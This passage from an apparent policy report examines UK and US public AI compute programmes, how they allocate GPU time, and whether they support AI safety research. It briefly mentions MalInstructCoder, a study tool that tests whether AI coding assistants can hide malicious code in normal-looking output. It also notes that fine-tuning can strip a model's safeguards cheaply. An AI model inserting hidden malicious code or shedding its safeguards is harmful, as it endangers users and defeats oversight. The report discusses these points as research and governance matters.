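The Roadmap introduced what DSIT calls a "refreshed allocation model". The department thought earlier schemes had put too much emphasis on keeping machines busy and too little on results. Under the new principles, it would back national priorities, prefer "big bets over small wins" and avoid spreading capacity thinly. It also guaranteed dedicated compute for two government bodies: the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies.

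AIRR's calls for applications became more focused on particular subjects during 2025. When AIRR launched in July, its two regular routes, Gateway and Rapid Access, had no list of favoured subjects. The Innovator route that followed in November was open to AI research in general, although UKRI particularly wanted projects that served the government's aims for growth, health, policing, opportunity and clean energy. Later that month, the *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) offered much larger awards, but only for AI-driven discovery and five fields of science: materials, nuclear fusion, medicine, engineering biology and quantum technology.

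By June 2026 the "open access" call had taken over the Innovator route's work and applied much the same list of categories to all its awards. One category, AI for scientific discovery, is broad enough to include new algorithms and software tools, but a researcher who wants more than a trial award now has good reason to present the work as AI for science.

Domestic firms have gained too. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* says it gives AIRR access to "a small number of strategically significant AI companies". It judges them on their importance to British capability, growth prospects, technical quality and need for compute. Public compute here works partly like venture capital. Tarre (2026), in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*, reported that Cosine, a London company that builds coding models, received 500,000 GPU hours in April 2026 and that the programme's venture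 arm secured an option to join its next funding round.

Supporters see this as protection against decisions made abroad. Hazell points to June 2026, when a US export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models for every customer. British firms that had built products on one of them lost access overnight. A model trained in Bristol would not have that problem. But AIRR's machines use American chips, so the government has reduced its dependence on foreign models while still relying on foreign hardware, which may explain its interest in British chip designs.

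The *Cloud access call* (2026) extended support for firms to commercial cloud services, offering credits instead of time on a state-owned machine. Firms had one week in July to apply for about 20 awards. Officials scored projects on national benefit, their chance of an AI breakthrough, the difference that public support would make, and whether the team could deliver. If too many firms applied, winners would be drawn by ballot from those that scored well enough on national benefit and delivery.

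AIRR is therefore a clearer case of allocation than NAIRR. But the government mostly steers compute towards scientific discovery and economic growth, not towards the risk-reducing technologies that Sastry and colleagues had in mind. Outside AISI's dedicated share, the nearest thing to a risk criterion in the calls is a general question about ethics and responsible research. A powerful new tool for engineering biology could score very well on the published criteria even if it also made dangerous work easier.

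### Demand and scrutiny

The University of Bristol, which runs Isambard-AI, reports that the machine served about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, and that every call for access was oversubscribed. The university does not say how many applicants it turned away.

Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups submitted over 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU hours. Isambard-AI would need about seventeen months to supply that much, even if it ran constantly and served nobody else. In April, the first six start-ups had shared just over 3 million hours, according to Underside's *UK Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a blog summary of the official announcement. The government responded in June by doubling the compute for start-ups. That will still leave most requests unmet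 because the original share was small, although firms have little reason to limit their requests when the compute is free.

Some of the work could also have run elsewhere. One of the ten projects that Bristol chose to celebrate the first year took two days on eight GPUs to adapt a weather model to map air pollution. That comes to 384 GPU hours, less than 4% of the largest Gateway award. Another of the ten, a set of language models for Welsh and other British languages, used more than half a million GPU hours and clearly needed a national supercomputer.

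The strongest official criticism came from the National Audit Office, which found that DSIT and UKRI had been too slow to replace ageing supercomputers. Reviews in 2021 and 2023 had both called for a published replacement plan, but the government did not publish one until the Roadmap. ARCHER2 was due to close in November 2026, at least 13 months before its Edinburgh successor switches on. UKRI says it can reduce the effect of the gap with several smaller systems and priority access for the researchers affected.

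That criticism is about general-purpose computing, but AIRR could face the same problem. The auditors note that supercomputers often need replacing after about five years. Isambard-AI will reach that age in 2030, when the twentyfold expansion is due, so the government may have to replace its largest AI machine while still paying for the expansion.

The auditors also criticised UKRI for having no consistent way to monitor how well its research facilities perform. At the Public Accounts Committee hearing in June 2026, UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, accepted the criticism. He said UKRI already measured scientific, social and commercial results, but not in the same way everywhere, and was moving to a single approach.

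The cloud pilot has a more promising design. Outside evaluators will survey and interview both winners and unsuccessful applicants, which could show what firms do when they don't get public compute. Because a ballot may decide some awards, the two groups could be similar enough for a fair comparison. But with only about 20 winners, the evaluators can detect only large effects.

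## Directing public compute to safety research, and what limits it

AIRR's calls for applications favour science and economic growth. Before either national programme opened, researchers had proposed using public compute to check the work of AI companies. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that governments pay for much more academic computing, so that people with no financial stake in an AI system could test its developer's claims. Academics could build open alternatives to commercial models, look for faults in commercial models, use AI to automate that search, and verify claims about how much compute a system took to train. Companies already donated some computing time, but Brundage and colleagues thought these donations depended too much on the companies' commercial fortunes to be reliable.

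Two years later, in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued that computing time would not be enough. They expected companies to keep their best models on their own servers and let outsiders use them only through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model and receive its answers. Training such a model cost millions of dollars, but studying a finished one could be very cheap. For example, they cited a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 that probably used at most 10,000 prompts and 10,000 answers of about 20 tokens each, or 400,000 tokens in all. At OpenAI's price of \$0.06 per thousand tokens, that comes to \$24.

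Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted NAIRR to build a platform where researchers could send prompts to many different models, fine-tune them (train them further on new data) and examine their internal workings. Researchers would be able to use their computing awards there even if a company hosted the model. NAIRR would also look for ways to persuade developers to take part.

Besiroglu and colleagues would favour giving public compute to research that companies are likely to neglect: understanding and scrutinising large models, making them safer and more secure, building open models for problems such as neglected tropical diseases, and trying out risky new ideas. Because these priorities extend beyond safety, a programme could follow them and still use most of its compute for medicine.

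They also found evidence that access to models affects what academics study. In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that anyone could download. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and closely related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. BERT was also a very good model for its time, so its popularity was not due to access alone.

### What safety research needs

Some safety research needs very little compute. A mathematical argument about how people could supervise a system more capable than themselves may need no model. Testing how a commercial model behaves usually takes only an API account and some credit, as in the GPT-3 study.

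Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model by reading or changing the numbers it computes while it runs. An ordinary commercial API does not expose these numbers, so researchers need either the model's weights (its learned parameters) or a special API that gives access to its internals.

They also need enough memory to load the model. Each parameter usually takes up two bytes, so a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, the entire memory of ten 80-gigabyte GPUs. A typical academic with four GPUs could not load it at that precision.

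Research on training methods needs the most compute. To test whether a new method makes models safer, a team has to train models with and without it, then repeat the comparison at several sizes to see whether the benefit holds in larger models. Automated testing can also require a lot of compute when it uses one model to probe another for weaknesses over a very large number of conversations. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, from the philanthropic research funder Schmidt Sciences, says leading AI companies currently do most of the safety research on the largest models.

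GPU hours are most useful for research on training and for interpretability work on models with public weights. They do little for researchers whose main problem is getting access to a closed model.

### Safety projects on NAIRR

The NAIRR pilot's first call came closest to reserving public compute for safety. In early 2024, NSF and the Department of Energy invited projects focused on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", according to MeriTalk's *NSF, DoE Award 35 Projects First-Round Access to NAIRR Pilot*. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), an NSF workshop report, lists the same focus among five goals for the whole pilot.

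The agencies chose 35 projects that May. The US Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) says 27 would use NSF-funded machines and eight would use the department's own. Some would study the safety and security of language models or ways to protect privacy. Others would map damage to permafrost, build a model for aquatic science or identify crop pests. The announcement does not say how much computing time any project would get.

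Individual awards show how broad the theme was. A team at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, planned to ensure that models interpreting images and text follow safety rules in uses such as self-driving cars. Vanderbilt University's *Novel approach to safeguard patient data included among NSF-led National AI Research* (2024) describes a project on protecting medical data. The three projects in Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* covered fast AI approximations of large simulations, tools for climate research and trustworthy AI for science. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reported that NSF's director praised the projects' "unbelievable span". The total of 35 projects is therefore a poor estimate of the number of safety projects, though such breadth may suit a general research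 programme.

The pilot's later support for safety research is harder to measure. NSF's two-year account reports a total of more than 600 research teams but does not divide them by subject. Any count from the pilot's public project list would depend heavily on the definition of safety. Securing medical images and preventing a model from deceiving its users could both count as "trustworthy AI", although only the second concerns control of the model itself.

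Two of the five projects NSF highlighted are clearly relevant to safety. One is the University of Louisiana at Lafayette's study of AI coding assistants. Its researchers built a tool called MalInstructCoder to test whether an assistant's output could look normal while hiding malicious code. NSF says the team uncovered a new cybersecurity risk. Outsiders found a weakness that companies could then fix, which is the kind of result Brundage and colleagues hoped for.

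The other is the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which will let US researchers study models' internals on the DeltaAI cluster. Sharing suits interpretability research because many groups can run experiments on one copy of a large model that a service keeps loaded, so each group no longer needs ten GPUs of its own. The Fabric is close to what Anderljung and colleagues proposed, at least for models whose developers publish the weights. In its account, NSF describes what researchers will be able to do but reports no findings, user numbers or amount of compute.

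### AISI and the Alignment Project

AISI has a dedicated share of AIRR, so safety research may receive more of AIRR's compute than the *AIRR Compute Opportunity* and other public calls suggest. AISI's web page *The Alignment Project* calls its staff's funding and computing resources "substantial" but gives no amount.

AISI funds researchers elsewhere through the Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The project began in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. It offered grants of up to £1 million each and up to £5 million in total in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

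More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The AI Security Institute (AISI) shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then, new partners had raised total funding to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. AISI does not say how much of the £5 million in credits the winners received.

The three projects that AISI describes in detail have very different computing needs:

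- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are using the theory of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. Much of that work needs little or no compute.
- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It has to build and train both parts.
- Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method designed to make it easier to predict what kind of model will result. They need to run it "at meaningful scale".

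AISI can adapt its support to each of these. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, a successful team might receive cash for salaries and other costs, cloud credits, or both. The option of cash also addresses the objection that researchers may need money more than computing time.

The amount of compute on offer is still modest. If a GPU hour costs £3, the £5 million AWS offer would buy about 1.7 million hours, slightly more than the largest single award in AIRR's 2026 open call. Setting aside about a fifth of that call's GPU hours for safety would have matched the AWS offer.

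Funding is also uncertain. AISI planned a second round for summer 2026 but now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Most of the first 60 projects are too recent to judge by their results.

### Whether public machines are large enough

Epoch AI estimates that private owners held 80% of AI computing capacity in 2025, which raises doubt about whether public machines can make a difference. Besiroglu and colleagues found that access to a government supercomputer had not closed the gap between academics and industry. As of 2022, the largest self-supervised model (one that learns from data without human labels) from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, which analyses proteins. Its developers used machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but training it took less than 1% of the compute used for industry's largest model.

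But safety researchers often study finished models, which takes far less compute than training them. Suppose a team has a full Gateway award from AIRR, 10,000 GPU hours or about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, and wants to test an open model with 70 billion parameters. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which gives:

1.4 × 10²² ÷ (2 × 70 × 10⁹) = 10¹¹ tokens

That is 100 billion tokens. Computers usually run models less efficiently than they train them, but even at a tenth of this rate the team could process 10 billion tokens, or 25,000 times as many as the GPT-3 bias study. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens, at the usual six operations per parameter per token, would take 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 3% of the award.

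Public compute is already large enough to be useful for these experiments, but it is too small for a university to repeat a leading company's training run or test whether a safety method still works at that scale. Sastry and colleagues mention a version of their "CERN for AI" devoted to safety as one way to go further. Nobody has built one, and its member countries would have to agree on who runs it and who can use the results.

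### Closed models

Even a much larger public cluster would not give researchers the weights of a company's unreleased model. Governments have the same problem. When the Alignment Project opened, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that a lack of direct access to weights and training data had hampered AISI's own tests of models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies were cooperating voluntarily, so AISI could not require them to give more access.

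In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues asked the government to help academics get access to large pre-trained models. They argued in their full submission that if AIRR was partly meant to let academics scrutinise leading models, access to those models might achieve this more directly than computing power. They recommended that AIRR provide both.

NAIRR has taken a step in this direction by giving researchers the model access that OpenAI and Anthropic donated. But an ordinary API mainly lets researchers test a model's behaviour. As Brundage and colleagues point out, running a copy of the model locally can reveal problems that remote testing misses.

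Anderljung and colleagues think a better API could close much of this gap by letting outsiders analyse a model's internal workings remotely while the company keeps the weights on its own servers. A public programme could pay for this access and promise strong security, and companies might accept because outside checks make their safety claims more believable. Governments could also require access to high-stakes models of their own.

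All of this depends on companies agreeing, and a company has less reason to agree the more it has to hide. Unless companies agree, researchers can only study open models and hope that their findings apply to closed ones. That is a reasonable way to develop a method, but it cannot show whether a particular closed model is safe.

### Research that adds to the risk

Sastry and colleagues expect the great majority of academics and non-profits to use subsidised compute for socially beneficial work. They still want governments to oversee how recipients use it, because poorly supervised science funding in other fields has paid for unjustifiably dangerous research.

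Safety projects can also create risks. MalInstructCoder reveals a weakness but also demonstrates an attack. The Stanford team in the Alignment Project will test whether a change to part of the model makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, companies could use it to build more capable models sooner, whether or not they adopt the parts that make training easier to predict.

GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommended that NAIRR use tiered access, with extra review for larger amounts of compute. Whittlestone and colleagues suggested a similar system for Britain. Tiered access would let reviewers focus on the projects most likely to produce powerful new models, without delaying hundreds of small ones.

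This approach can miss dangerous work that needs little compute. Fine-tuning an existing model to remove its safeguards takes far less compute than training one, so it could easily fall below the threshold for extra review. As a partial remedy for models on a shared platform, Anderljung and colleagues propose that researchers apply separately to use those with a high potential for misuse, and that the operator restrict some requests and monitor activity for signs of abuse. Neither safeguard addresses useful safety findings that also speed up AI development. Reviewers would have to weigh the safety benefit against the faster development before making an award, and they may not be able to predict either.

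### Who gets the money

Public compute may also strengthen the companies that already dominate AI. Davies and Vipra call this "value capture", where the government pays and private companies receive most of the benefit. Public programmes rely heavily on large suppliers. Nvidia says researchers built MIST, a family of chemistry models, with a 40-GPU Nvidia cluster they received through NAIRR. Firms that won credits in AIRR's *Cloud access call* must spend them with approved cloud providers.

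Davies and Vipra suggest several responses. Public facilities could reserve some capacity for testing chips from smaller firms, as the UK's planned £750 million machine may do. Independent advisers, including academics and civil society groups, could make it harder for large companies to influence a programme. Competition authorities could require dominant firms to give fair access to essential technology such as CUDA, the software that developers need to use Nvidia's chips. This could matter more than any purchasing rule, because public programmes make up too little of the market to change it through spending.

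They also propose conditions for users, such as publishing their results, sharing the models they train and testing them for safety. Publishing results and models would help keep the benefits public, but releasing models could conflict with precautions against misuse, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have downloaded it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest hosting models on a public API, which would let other researchers use them without releasing the weights.

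Independence may be a bigger concern for safety research than market power. Companies contributed \$80 million to the NAIRR pilot and the federal government \$30 million, according to Davies and Vipra. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also support it. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, which should limit the donors' influence over individual awards. But the programme depends partly on companies whose products its researchers may need to criticise, and those companies could decline to fund the next round.
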